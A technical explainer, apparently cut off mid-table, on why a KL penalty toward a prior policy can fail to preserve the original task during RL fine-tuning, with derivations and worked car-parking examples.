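# Why a KL penalty toward a prior policy can fail to preserve the original task when the new objective is orthogonal to it

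## A working policy and an added objective

In reinforcement learning, fine-tuning means taking a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on observations) that already does one task and training it further for an added objective. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a policy that parks a simulated car in a given bay in 99% of attempts. The added objective is to avoid touching the lines of the bay, which the starting policy does in only 58% of attempts. The car loses one point whenever it touches a line. This penalty carries no information about how to park, and a car that never goes near a bay avoids it completely. Whoever does the fine-tuning is assumed not to know the reward that produced the parking skill, so the policy is the only record of how to park.

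The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write that the problems this penalty is meant to limit in language models include loss of earlier abilities, drift in the language itself and over-optimisation of the reward. In theory, under certain assumptions, the policy that best trades the added reward against the penalty is also the best policy for both tasks together. Yet when Li and colleagues trained the car with one version of the penalty, its success rate at parking stayed close to zero throughout training. They attributed this partly to the two rewards being "mostly orthogonal".

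### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the situation at one moment. For the car, it consists of position, velocity, heading and rate of turn. An *action* is what the policy controls, here an acceleration and a steering angle. The *policy*, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. It also takes as input the state the car should end up in. The policy before fine-tuning is the *prior policy*, or reference policy, and π without further marks refers to it.

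A *reward* is a number the car receives after each step. *Residual Q-Learning* specifies both of the car's rewards. The basic reward r is minus a weighted distance between the car's state and the target state, so each step spent away from the target lowers the total reward, and a slow approach lowers it more than a quick one. The add-on reward r_R is −1 at any step where the car touches a line and 0 otherwise. Parking success is measured separately, by whether the car gets within a threshold of the target state in 100 steps or fewer.

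The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The standard goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected return (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A *value function* gives the expected return from a state onwards, and a *Q-function*, Q(s,a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s. When parking a car, turning the wheel too late barely lowers the reward at that moment but lowers it much more a few steps later, when the car is at the wrong angle to the bay. The Q-value of the late turn includes that later loss.

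Many algorithms maximise reward plus α times *entropy*, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The policy that maximises this sum is *soft-optimal*, and it has a simple form:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z_s}\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Z_s only scales the probabilities so they add up to one. Q* is the soft Q-function, which includes future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. The weight α is the *temperature*, which sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. If steering left is worth −7 and steering right −8, the soft-optimal policy steers left 73% of the time at α = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at α = 0.1.

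Taking logarithms of the formula gives α log π(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − α log Z_s. Within one state, the differences between a soft-optimal policy's log-probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another. With α = 1, we can recover the one-point gap between left and right from their probabilities, 73% and 27%, without seeing the reward. In this sense, the prior policy is a record of how to park. This requires the prior to be soft-optimal for the basic task. Li and colleagues assume that it is, even for policies that only imitate demonstrations, reasoning that the assumption allows for imperfect demonstrators.

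### KL divergence

Take a single state with two possible actions: drive straight in, or swing wide first. The prior policy drives straight in with probability 0.9 and swings wide with probability 0.1. The new policy, call it π̂, does each half the time. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, and the average runs over the distribution that comes first:

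$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies generally changes its value, which is one reason it is not a true distance, though Lambert notes that people in the field call it one for convenience. Researchers working on fine-tuning usually call the version with the new policy first *reverse KL* and the version with the prior first *forward KL*.

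The difference between forward and reverse KL grows at the extremes. If the new policy always drives straight in, the reverse KL is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while the forward KL is infinite because the prior sometimes swings wide. If the new policy instead adds a third manoeuvre that the prior never uses, the reverse KL becomes infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the contrast in terms of coverage, with forward KL penalising a policy for assigning too little probability where the reference has support, and reverse KL discouraging outputs that are unlikely under the reference.

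Fine-tuning usually penalises reverse KL. Lambert describes it as the most common choice for language models as of 2026, and Li and colleagues also use it for the car. It is popular partly because it is easy to estimate. It averages over the new policy's own actions, which training generates anyway, so an estimate requires only the log-probabilities that the two policies give to those actions. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a forward KL penalty instead splits the objective into a reward term and a behavioural-cloning term, which trains the new policy to imitate actions drawn from the reference policy.

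Some direct comparisons also favour reverse KL, but they measured how well the model learned the new objective, not how much of an old ability it kept. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that reverse KL worked better for training a small language model on mathematics, and attributed this to forward KL probably keeping entropy higher than is useful there. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared the two directions for a penalty toward the policy that had generated the training samples, and found that forward KL gave steadier learning but lower final performance.

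### Policy customization

Li and colleagues call their problem *policy customization*: train a new policy that inherits the properties of the prior and also meets additional requirements. They make this exact by defining a single *full task* whose reward is

$$\omega r + r_R$$

where the weight ω sets how much the basic task counts against the new requirement. The answer they want is the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, restate the problem as jointly optimising the prior's own objective and the additional ones, which is perhaps the clearest short version.

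This would be an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem if r were known, but it is not. Li and colleagues care most about policies that imitate human demonstrations, such as driving policies, for which nobody wrote down a reward. One could first infer r from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and then train on the sum, but they regard that as hard to do well in some environments. Their own method, residual Q-learning, learns only the difference between the full-task and basic-task value functions and takes the rest from log π. In the parking experiment, they wrote the basic reward and used it to train the prior and score the results, but deliberately withheld it from the customization methods under test.

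The papers on policy customization call extra training before deployment "offline" and planning during execution "online". For example, *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) customizes a policy "online" by searching over action sequences while the policy runs, without retraining it. Below, offline instead means learning from recorded data, and online means learning from data that the current policy collects.

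### Three ways to use the prior

Li and colleagues test three simpler alternatives to residual Q-learning on the car. All three put the prior directly into the training objective.

The **update penalty** acts each time the algorithm improves the policy. In each state s, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\left[\tilde Q_R(s,a) - \hat\alpha\log\hat\pi(a|s)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

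Here Q̃_R is the soft Q-function for the add-on reward alone, α̂ is the temperature of the new policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The form comes from AWAC, an algorithm that uses such a penalty to stabilize and speed up fine-tuning.

The **reward penalty** changes the reward itself. At every step the car receives

$$r_R(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

and a standard algorithm then maximises the return. Li and colleagues took this version from early work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences. Without discounting, the log-ratios over an episode add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes.

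The **likelihood reward** drops the new policy from the formula and pays for actions that the prior finds likely:

$$r_R(s,a) + \omega'\log\pi(a|s)$$

The objective also includes an entropy bonus with its own weight, α̂. The weight ω′ is ω times the prior policy's temperature α. Because α is unknown, ω′ has to be tuned.

The update penalty and the reward penalty use the same divergence, but only the reward penalty includes later divergence in the value of the current action. Suppose the car can swing wide now, a manoeuvre the prior sometimes uses, but doing so commits it to twenty steps of steering that the prior would almost never choose. Under the reward penalty, the value of swinging wide includes the penalties for all twenty steps. Under the update penalty it does not, because Q̃_R includes only future line touches and entropy bonuses, and the divergence term compares the two policies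 only in the present state. The algorithm penalises the later steps when it updates the policy in those states, but those penalties do not affect the earlier decision to swing wide.

The reward penalty and the likelihood reward both count over time, and differ in what they pay for. With the two-action policies from before, the terms come to:

| | Straight in | Swing wide | Average under the new policy |
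|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the prior | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Reward-penalty term, for β = 1 | +0.59 | −1.61 | −0.51 |
| Likelihood term, for ω′ = 1 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

The reward penalty adds a small bonus for driving straight in, because the new policy does it less often than the prior did. The likelihood term depends only on the prior and is never positive here. The two averages differ by 0.69, which is exactly the entropy of the new policy. The reward penalty is therefore a likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus, both with weight β, whereas with the likelihood reward the two weights can be set separately.

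Language-model training involves a similar choice of where to put the penalty. Shah and colleagues describe one family of methods that adds it to the reward and another, popular since the algorithm GRPO, that adds it directly to the loss. Roughly, a penalty in the reward makes the gradient account for how each token affects divergence later in the text, while automatic differentiation omits that effect when the penalty is in the loss.

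### What "preserve" can mean

People who add any of these terms want to preserve what the prior could do, and the word covers at least three different things.

Staying close to the prior policy can mean staying close in distribution, so that both policies give each action a similar probability. KL divergence measures this closeness, and computing it requires no knowledge of the original task.

Preserving the original task can also mean keeping the prior's basic score. Li and colleagues test whether the customised policy "maintains the same level of performance on the basic task", and report both the average basic reward and the success rate, which may not change together. A policy can pass this test without staying close to the prior. Their residual method found a very different route into the parking bay from the prior's and still parked in 98.7% of attempts.

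Preserving the original task can also mean matching the basic reward of the full-task optimum, which may be lower than the prior's. Wang and colleagues point out that when the add-on task contradicts the basic one, the best policy for the sum may give up some basic reward, so they report the basic and add-on rewards separately as well as the total. In a highway task from Li and colleagues, the prior drives through three-lane traffic and earns a basic reward of 44.7, while the add-on reward favours the rightmost lane. A policy trained directly on both rewards earned a basic reward of 42.0. A customised policy that also earned 42.0 would fall 6% short of the prior but match the policy trained on both rewards.

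Chen and colleagues would ideally measure how close a policy is to the soft-optimal policy for the true combined reward, but they acknowledge that this isn't possible when the reward is implicit in a person's preferences. They instead use synthetic tests where they know the reward. Even then, they compare against a trained policy that only approximates the optimum and has its own training errors. The optimum also depends on ω, because the more the basic task counts, the less performance on it the best policy gives up.

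## Theory: when the penalty is the right objective for both tasks

The KL-penalized reward can have exactly the same optimum as the full-task reward ωr + r_R, even though its formula contains only r_R and the log-probabilities of two policies, not the unknown basic reward r. This is possible because the log-probabilities of a soft-optimal prior already contain r, plus a term that does not affect which policy is best.

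### What the prior's log-probabilities contain

Write Q for the soft Q-function of the basic task and V(s) for α log Z_s. V(s) is the soft value of a state: the largest sum of rewards and entropy bonuses that any policy can expect to collect from s onwards. In this notation, the formula for the prior's log-probabilities is

$$\alpha\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q(s,a) is the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, which is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′. Substituting gives

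$$\alpha\log\pi(a|s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this identity holds for every state and action, including actions the policy rarely takes. The paper also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function that satisfy the identity everywhere must be the soft-optimal policy and its value function.

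Take the earlier choice between steering left, worth −7, and steering right, worth −8, at α = 1 and without discounting. Suppose both actions give an immediate reward of −1, and steering right loses the extra point only later, when the car is at the wrong angle to the bay. The next state is then worth −6 after left and −7 after right. V(s) is −6.69, so the identity gives −1 − 6 + 6.69 = −0.31 for left and −1 − 7 + 6.69 = −1.31 for right. These are the logarithms of 73% and 27%. The immediate rewards are equal, but the log-probabilities differ by one point, the full later loss. A mistake therefore lowers the log-probability of the step where the car makes it and is not counted again in later steps, because the identity measures each of them against the value of the state the car is already in.

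The terms in V cancel in pairs over an episode. The value of the second state appears with a plus sign at the first step and with a minus sign at the second, and so on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T V(s_T) - V(s_0)$$

Adding up α log π over an episode gives the total basic reward, minus the value of the starting state, plus the discounted value of the final state. The starting value is a constant because no policy can change it. The final term disappears if the episode ends in a state of value zero or runs long enough for discounting to make it negligible, which leaves the total basic reward minus a constant. Nachum and colleagues showed that the values of the states in between cancel along any sequence of actions, whichever policy produced it, so the result also holds for the new policy.

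Researchers call terms of this form *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that such a term never changes the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to soft-optimal policies.

α log π is only one of many rewards that make the prior soft-optimal, though. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v(s), exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its value function. The prior therefore has one such reward for each v, and α log π is the one for which v is zero everywhere. These rewards differ only by shaping terms, so it doesn't matter which of them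 we add r_R to, provided that the shaping terms still cancel.

### From the penalty to the full task

Written out as a likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus, the reward penalty gives

$$r_R - \beta\log\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} = r_R + \beta\log\pi(a|s) - \beta\log\hat\pi(a|s)$$

If β equals the prior's temperature α, the identity turns this into

$$r_R + r + \big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)\big) - \alpha\log\hat\pi(a|s)$$

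The bracket adds up to a constant over the episode, and the last term is, on average, α times the entropy of the new policy. Dropping the constant leaves the objective that defines the soft-optimal policy for r + r_R at temperature α. So a reward penalty with β = α has the same optimum as the full task with ω = 1, even though r does not appear in the penalized objective. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this the reward view of the penalty and argue that it justifies the penalty better than the usual reason, which is only that the fine-tuned model should not drift too far.

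For any other β, the same substitution gives β/α times the basic reward:

$$r_R + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,r + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)\big) - \beta\log\hat\pi(a|s)$$

The optimum is now the soft-optimal policy for a full task with weight ω = β/α, at temperature β. Choosing β therefore also sets the weight of the basic task. Raising β makes the basic task count for more and the policy more random. Multiplying the whole objective by α/β gives an equivalent problem that is perhaps easier to think about, that of maximising r + (α/β)r_R at the prior's temperature α. Here β changes only the weight of the add-on reward, and the balance between basic reward and entropy stays as it was in the prior.

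The same β can imply very different weights on the basic task. For three simulated robots, *Residual Policy Gradient* trained the prior policies at temperatures of about 0.13 for a running cheetah, 0.001 for a one-legged hopper and 0.0001 for a four-legged ant. A fine-tuner who didn't know these temperatures and set β = 0.01 for all three would give the basic task a weight of 0.07 for the cheetah, 10 for the hopper and 100 for the ant.

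If the algorithm adds an entropy bonus of weight α̂ on top of the penalty, the implied weight on the basic reward is still β/α, but the temperature rises to β + α̂. With no add-on reward, the optimum under the penalty alone is the prior for any β, but the extra bonus makes the optimum more random than the prior. This matters in practice because soft actor-critic, which Li and colleagues ran on the penalised reward, has an entropy bonus of its own.

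Adamczyk and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the prior was itself trained with a KL penalty toward an earlier policy. The prior is then fine-tuned on a change in reward, with the same coefficient and a penalty toward the prior. The resulting optimum is exactly the one for the old reward plus the change, with a penalty toward the earlier policy. The entropy bonus is the special case in which the earlier policy picks actions uniformly at random. In theory, one can therefore fine-tune several times in a row, each time with a penalty toward the latest policy, and still reach the optimum for the sum of all the rewards.

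### Origins in control theory

The KL penalty began as a way to penalize control, with no earlier task to protect. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities when left alone. A controller can change those probabilities in almost any way. The total penalty at each step is the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the original ones, plus a term that depends on the current state. This makes the best controller easy to write down. The controlled probability of moving to a state is proportional to the uncontrolled probability times exp(−v), where v is the expected total future penalty from that state.

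*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin toss in which heads loses one point. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. The expected loss, including the KL penalty for the bias, is then 0.38, compared with 0.50 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for ruling out heads altogether.

In most of these problems, the reference is a random walk or a diffusion that describes the system's uncontrolled behavior. In fine-tuning, the reference is a trained policy. *Residual Policy Gradient* traces the formula through several reinforcement-learning papers to Jaques and colleagues (2017), who added β log(π/π̂) to the reward at every step, and from there to the language-model fine-tuning of Ziegler and colleagues (2019). The formula hardly changed, but a trained policy, unlike a random walk, has skills that can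 be lost, and its log-probabilities contain the reward for its task.

The best policy still never uses an action that the prior never takes, however large the add-on reward. This follows from Todorov's requirement that the controlled probability of a move be zero wherever the uncontrolled probability is zero, a condition imposed partly to rule out physically impossible jumps.

### What has to be true of the prior

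By a theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Using the penalty with β = α is therefore always equivalent to optimising r_R plus that reward. The assumptions ensure that this reward is the basic reward, or at least a shaped version of it.

The prior has to be optimal for the basic task. Li and colleagues also trained a parking policy by imitation, and it reached the bay in only 71% of attempts. Its log-probabilities define a task for which that policy is optimal, so a penalty toward it preserves its typical errors as much as its skill. For language models, *Residual Policy Gradient* has to assume that human language follows a Boltzmann distribution (the exponential form of a soft-optimal policy) for some implicit reward, and that the original model is close to optimal for that reward. The penalty then preserves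 whatever makes a text likely, which may or may not be the ability that someone wanted to keep.

The prior has to be soft-optimal, not just optimal. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the counterexamples of a deterministic policy, which always takes the best action, and an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes the best action except for a small share of random choices. Both show which action is best but not how much worse the others are. An epsilon-greedy driver is as likely to steer slightly wide as to reverse into a wall. The penalty is then the same for both, so an add-on reward large enough to make the car steer wide would also be large enough to make it reverse into the wall. The paper also shows that its results hold for policies that maximise reward plus some other strongly convex regulariser, a smooth bonus that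 plays the role of entropy. But the recovered reward is then different, so log π is the right quantity only where the bonus was entropy.

Anyone who knows r can test this assumption using a result from Nachum and colleagues. In a deterministic environment, a soft-optimal policy must have the same discounted sum of r − α log π along any two routes with the same start state, end state and number of steps.

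The prior's temperature sets the implied weight, but an imitated policy has no training temperature. Its probabilities determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, r/α, so doubling both leaves them unchanged. A weight of ω = 1 on the basic task is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen scale for r.

The shaping term cancels only if the environment still behaves as it did for the prior. Adamczyk and colleagues give the example of a maze whose floor becomes more slippery. The prior's log-probabilities contain E[V(s′)] averaged over the old consequences of each action, while the new policy experiences the new ones. The penalty then optimises the basic reward plus a leftover:

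$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[V(s')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[V(s')]$$

Suppose braking hard used to leave the car in a state worth −6, but on ice leaves it in a state worth −20. Without discounting, the leftover adds 14 points for braking hard, which exactly offsets the drop in value. The penalty therefore favours the old behaviour where the change has made it harmful.

A change of discount factor has a similar effect. Adamczyk and colleagues mention this case without working it out, but the result follows directly from the identity. If the prior used discount γ and the fine-tuning uses γ̂, the leftover is (γ − γ̂)E[V(s′)] at each step. With γ = 0.99 for the prior and no discounting during fine-tuning, the new policy loses half a point each time it moves into a state worth 50, so it has a slight incentive to avoid the states that are best for the basic task.

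Finally, all of this has to hold in the states the new policy visits, where the prior may have had little or no training. *Residual Q-Learning* lists this as a limitation of its method, but it applies equally to every objective that uses log π.

The theorem also concerns only the optimum of an objective, which a learning algorithm may never reach. *Residual Policy Gradient* reports that the penalty with matching temperatures should in theory have done best in the paper's tests, but that the assumption of a soft-optimal prior does not hold in practice. The paper therefore tunes the two weights, ω′ and α̂, separately.

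### Learning only the difference

Residual Q-learning reaches the same optimum by another route. The soft Q-function for the full task, Q̂, satisfies

$$\hat Q(s,a) = r_R + \omega r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\alpha\log\int\exp\left(\frac{\hat Q(s',a')}{\hat\alpha}\right)da'\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the full-task value of the next state, and the integral becomes a sum when there are only a few actions. The equation can't be used directly because r is unknown, so Li and colleagues define the residual Q_R = Q̂ − ωQ and look for an equation that contains Q_R alone.

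Since Q = r + γE[V(s′)], they can replace r by Q − γE[V(s′)]. This turns ωr into ωQ − ωγE[V(s′)], and the ωQ disappears when they subtract it to form the residual. Inside the integral, they write Q̂ as Q_R + ωQ and use the identity again, which turns ωQ(s′,a′) into ωα log π(a′|s′) + ωV(s′). V(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the integral and the logarithm as +ωγE[V(s′)], and cancels the term left over from r. The result is

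$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\alpha\log\int\exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s',a') + \omega'\log\pi(a'|s')}{\hat\alpha}\right)da'\right]$$

with ω′ = ωα, and the customised policy is

$$\hat\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_R(s,a) + \omega'\log\pi(a|s)}{\hat\alpha}\right)$$

The algorithm needs only the add-on reward, the prior's log-probabilities and the two weights, not r or V. It can update Q_R from experience just as ordinary soft Q-learning updates Q.

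Adding ω′ log π(a|s) to both sides of the equation for Q_R gives an ordinary soft Q-function for the likelihood reward r_R + ω′ log π. The optimal policy is therefore the same, but a neural network has to learn a different function.

Suppose that the add-on reward is zero everywhere and α̂ = ω′. The residual is then zero everywhere, because the integral reduces to the prior's total probability, which is one, and the logarithm of one is zero. A network that starts near zero has almost nothing to learn, and the policy equals the prior from the beginning. With the likelihood reward, the network has to learn ω′ log π(a|s) before the policy behaves like the prior. That function can be very steep. For example, if the prior chooses a steering angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, an angle 0.5 away from the mean has a log-density 50 nats lower than the mean. Until the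 network has fitted this shape, the car does not drive like the prior, and it collects its training data from the wrong places. Li and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why the likelihood reward had trouble in the parking experiment.

### Why the update penalty is only an approximation

The recursion for Q_R also shows what the update penalty leaves out. When actions are continuous, Li and colleagues estimate the next state's value by drawing an action a′ from the new policy. The two Q-functions then satisfy

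$$Q_R(s,a) = r_R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_R(s',a') + \omega'\log\pi(a'|s') - \hat\alpha\log\hat\pi(a'|s')\right]$$

$$\tilde Q_R(s,a) = r_R + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde Q_R(s',a') - \hat\alpha\log\hat\pi(a'|s')\right]$$

The update penalty uses Q̃_R, which lacks the term ω′ log π(a′|s′). The basic task affects future value only through that term. With ω′ = α̂ = β, the last two terms in the equation for Q_R combine into −β log(π̂/π), so Q_R is the add-on return minus all later penalties.

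Li and colleagues describe the outcome as a greedy approximation, which estimates the full-task Q-function by adding the optimal Q-functions of the two tasks. But the basic Q-function gives the return if the car then tries only to park well, while the add-on Q-function gives the return if it then tries only to avoid lines. A single policy may not be able to achieve both returns.

Work on composing soft-optimal solutions deals with the same problem. Adamczyk and colleagues, building on Hunt and colleagues (2019), derive the correction that turns a combination of old Q-functions into the exact one for the combined task. For a weighted average of rewards, the correction comes from the Rényi divergence (a relative of KL divergence) between the policies for the separate tasks. It vanishes if the tasks require the same behaviour and matters more the more those behaviours differ. The uncorrected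 estimate can still be good. Adamczyk and colleagues found that, in a small spiral maze where reaching either of two walls counted as success, taking the larger of the two old Q-values came quite close to the optimum.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled returns, can contain the same shortcut. *Residual Policy Gradient* points out that when an entropy bonus is added as a separate term in the loss, as is common, it credits an action only with the policy's entropy in the state where the action was taken, not with entropy at later steps. A KL penalty added to the loss likewise leaves out the action's effect on KL at later steps.

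The update penalty and the reward penalty agree when an episode consists of a single decision, because there is no later divergence to ignore. They can differ when an episode has two or more decisions.

### A two-step example

A policy first chooses between entering a state s₁ and finishing safely, and the prior does each half the time. In s₁, the prior takes an action x with probability 0.01. Taking x earns an add-on reward of 4 but fails the basic task. Every other choice completes the task and earns no add-on reward. Both penalties have coefficient 1, with no extra entropy bonus and no discounting.

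The two penalties have the same effect in s₁ because nothing comes after it. The best policy multiplies the prior probability of x by e⁴, or about 54.6, which gives x a weight of 0.546 against 0.99 for the alternative. Normalizing these weights raises the probability of x from 1% to 35.5%.

They differ in the choice before it. Under the update penalty, s₁ is worth the add-on reward that the policy expects to earn there, 0.355 × 4 = 1.42. The reward penalty also subtracts the 0.99 nats of divergence required to earn that reward, so s₁ is worth only 0.43. The probability of entering s₁ is e^1.42/(e^1.42 + 1), or 80.6%, under the update penalty and e^0.43/(e^0.43 + 1), or 60.6%, under the reward penalty.

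| | Prior | Reward penalty | Update penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters s₁ | 50% | 60.6% | 80.6% |
| Takes x once in s₁ | 1% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Fails the basic task | 0.5% | 21.5% | 28.6% |
| Expected add-on reward | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Divergence over the episode (nats) | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Add-on reward minus divergence | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The update penalty yields more add-on reward, but the extra divergence outweighs the gain, so the total is worse and the failure rate is higher.

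The 21.5% is probably the more striking number. If the prior is soft-optimal at α = 1, the reward penalty is exactly the right objective here, yet the failure rate rises from one in 200 to more than one in five. At α = 1, a probability of 1% means x is only ln 99, or about 4.6 points, worse than the alternative. The add-on reward of 4 makes up most of that difference, so the best policy for both tasks together takes x quite often.

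If failing the basic task actually loses 100 points, a soft-optimal prior that still takes x 1% of the time must have a temperature of about 21.8, and a coefficient of 1 gives the basic task a weight of only 0.046. Setting β = 21.8 instead would keep the failure rate at 0.6%. The prior's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the fine-tuner cannot use them to determine which coefficient is right.

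## Theory: what it means for the added objective to be orthogonal

The equivalence between the reward penalty and the full task holds for any add-on reward r_R, because the derivation is the same whether r_R favours the behaviour that r rewards, opposes it or has nothing to do with it. Yet in *Residual Q-Learning*, Li and colleagues name the "mostly orthogonal" rewards as a crucial factor in the penalty's failure on the car. Whether that can be right depends on which of at least four meanings "orthogonal" has here.

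### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Li and colleagues use "orthogonal" to mean that the add-on reward encodes only the additional requirement. This definition describes what the add-on reward encodes, not how the two rewards vary together. They may well be related in practice, because the car has to be near a bay both to park and to touch a line.

Two rewards are orthogonal in the statistical sense if they are *uncorrelated* under the prior, meaning that the product of their deviations from their means averages to zero. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count one reward as a reasonable proxy for another only if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that a base policy visits. An uncorrelated added reward would therefore not count as a proxy for the original task.

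Two objectives can also have perpendicular *gradients*. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the objective fastest. If two gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one leaves the other objective unchanged to first order. Whether they are perpendicular depends on how the parameters determine the policy. For a single decision, having perpendicular gradients is equivalent to having zero correlation if the policy can set every probability freely and we measure step size by KL divergence.

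Finally, "orthogonal" can mean that the two tasks involve different states or prompts. For example, someone might fine-tune a language model on arithmetic and want it to keep translating. The added reward is zero on translation prompts, so the best policy there is the prior. A policy stored as a table would keep the ability automatically, but a neural network uses the same parameters for both tasks. The penalty usually covers only the training prompts, so training on arithmetic can worsen translation without increasing the penalty. This meaning doesn't fit the car example, because the car has to park and avoid the lines in the same states.

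### How the basic reward changes

For a single decision, the reward penalty has the optimum

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{\lambda r_R(a)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here λ is the inverse of the penalty's strength, unlike the λ in the update penalty, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the policy is the prior, and it moves further from the prior as λ grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula as its starting point, with a whole response in place of the action.

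The derivative of log Z(λ) is the average add-on reward, so taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(a) = r_R(a) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_R]$$

Actions with above-average add-on reward become more likely and the others less likely. Multiplying by the basic reward and averaging over the policy's actions gives the effect on the basic task:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[r\,(r_R - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r_R])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, r_R)$$

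The covariance is taken under the current policy π_λ, not under the prior. Zero correlation under the prior therefore guarantees a zero rate of change only at λ = 0. This protects the basic task to first order, but the covariance can become negative as soon as the policy moves away from the prior.

Statistical independence is much stronger. If r and r_R are independent under the prior, the average of their product splits into two factors, and one of them cancels:

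$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r\,e^{\lambda r_R}]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\lambda r_R}]} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$$

The expected basic reward stays the same for every λ. Suppose a car parks successfully 90% of the time and turns its headlights on 10% of the time, whether or not it parks well. The add-on reward is 1 when the headlights are on. At λ = 3, the best policy has them on 69% of the time and still parks successfully 90% of the time.

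It is enough for the average basic reward to be the same at every level of the add-on reward. This condition is generally weaker than full independence, but the two are equivalent if the basic reward only records success or failure.

With several states, the covariance within each state is what matters, because the policy can shift probability between actions but not between the situations it starts from. A correlation pooled across states can be misleading. Easy bays may give high values of both rewards and narrow bays low values of both, which makes the pooled correlation positive even if, within each bay, the manoeuvres that best avoid the lines are the ones that most often fail to park.

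If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, the same formula applies to whole episodes under the reward penalty, with returns in place of rewards. Language models meet the first condition because each new token simply extends the text.

### An uncorrelated reward that ruins the basic task

Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with prior probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and add-on rewards −1, 0 and 1. Only the middle action succeeds at the basic task. Task success and add-on reward have zero correlation under the prior, because the two failing actions are equally likely and have opposite add-on rewards. The gradients of the two objectives are also perpendicular at the prior.

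| λ | Basic success | Average add-on reward | Covariance | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 89.95% | 0.01 | −0.009 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 85.4% | 0.11 | −0.095 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 47.2% | 0.53 | −0.248 | 0.93 |

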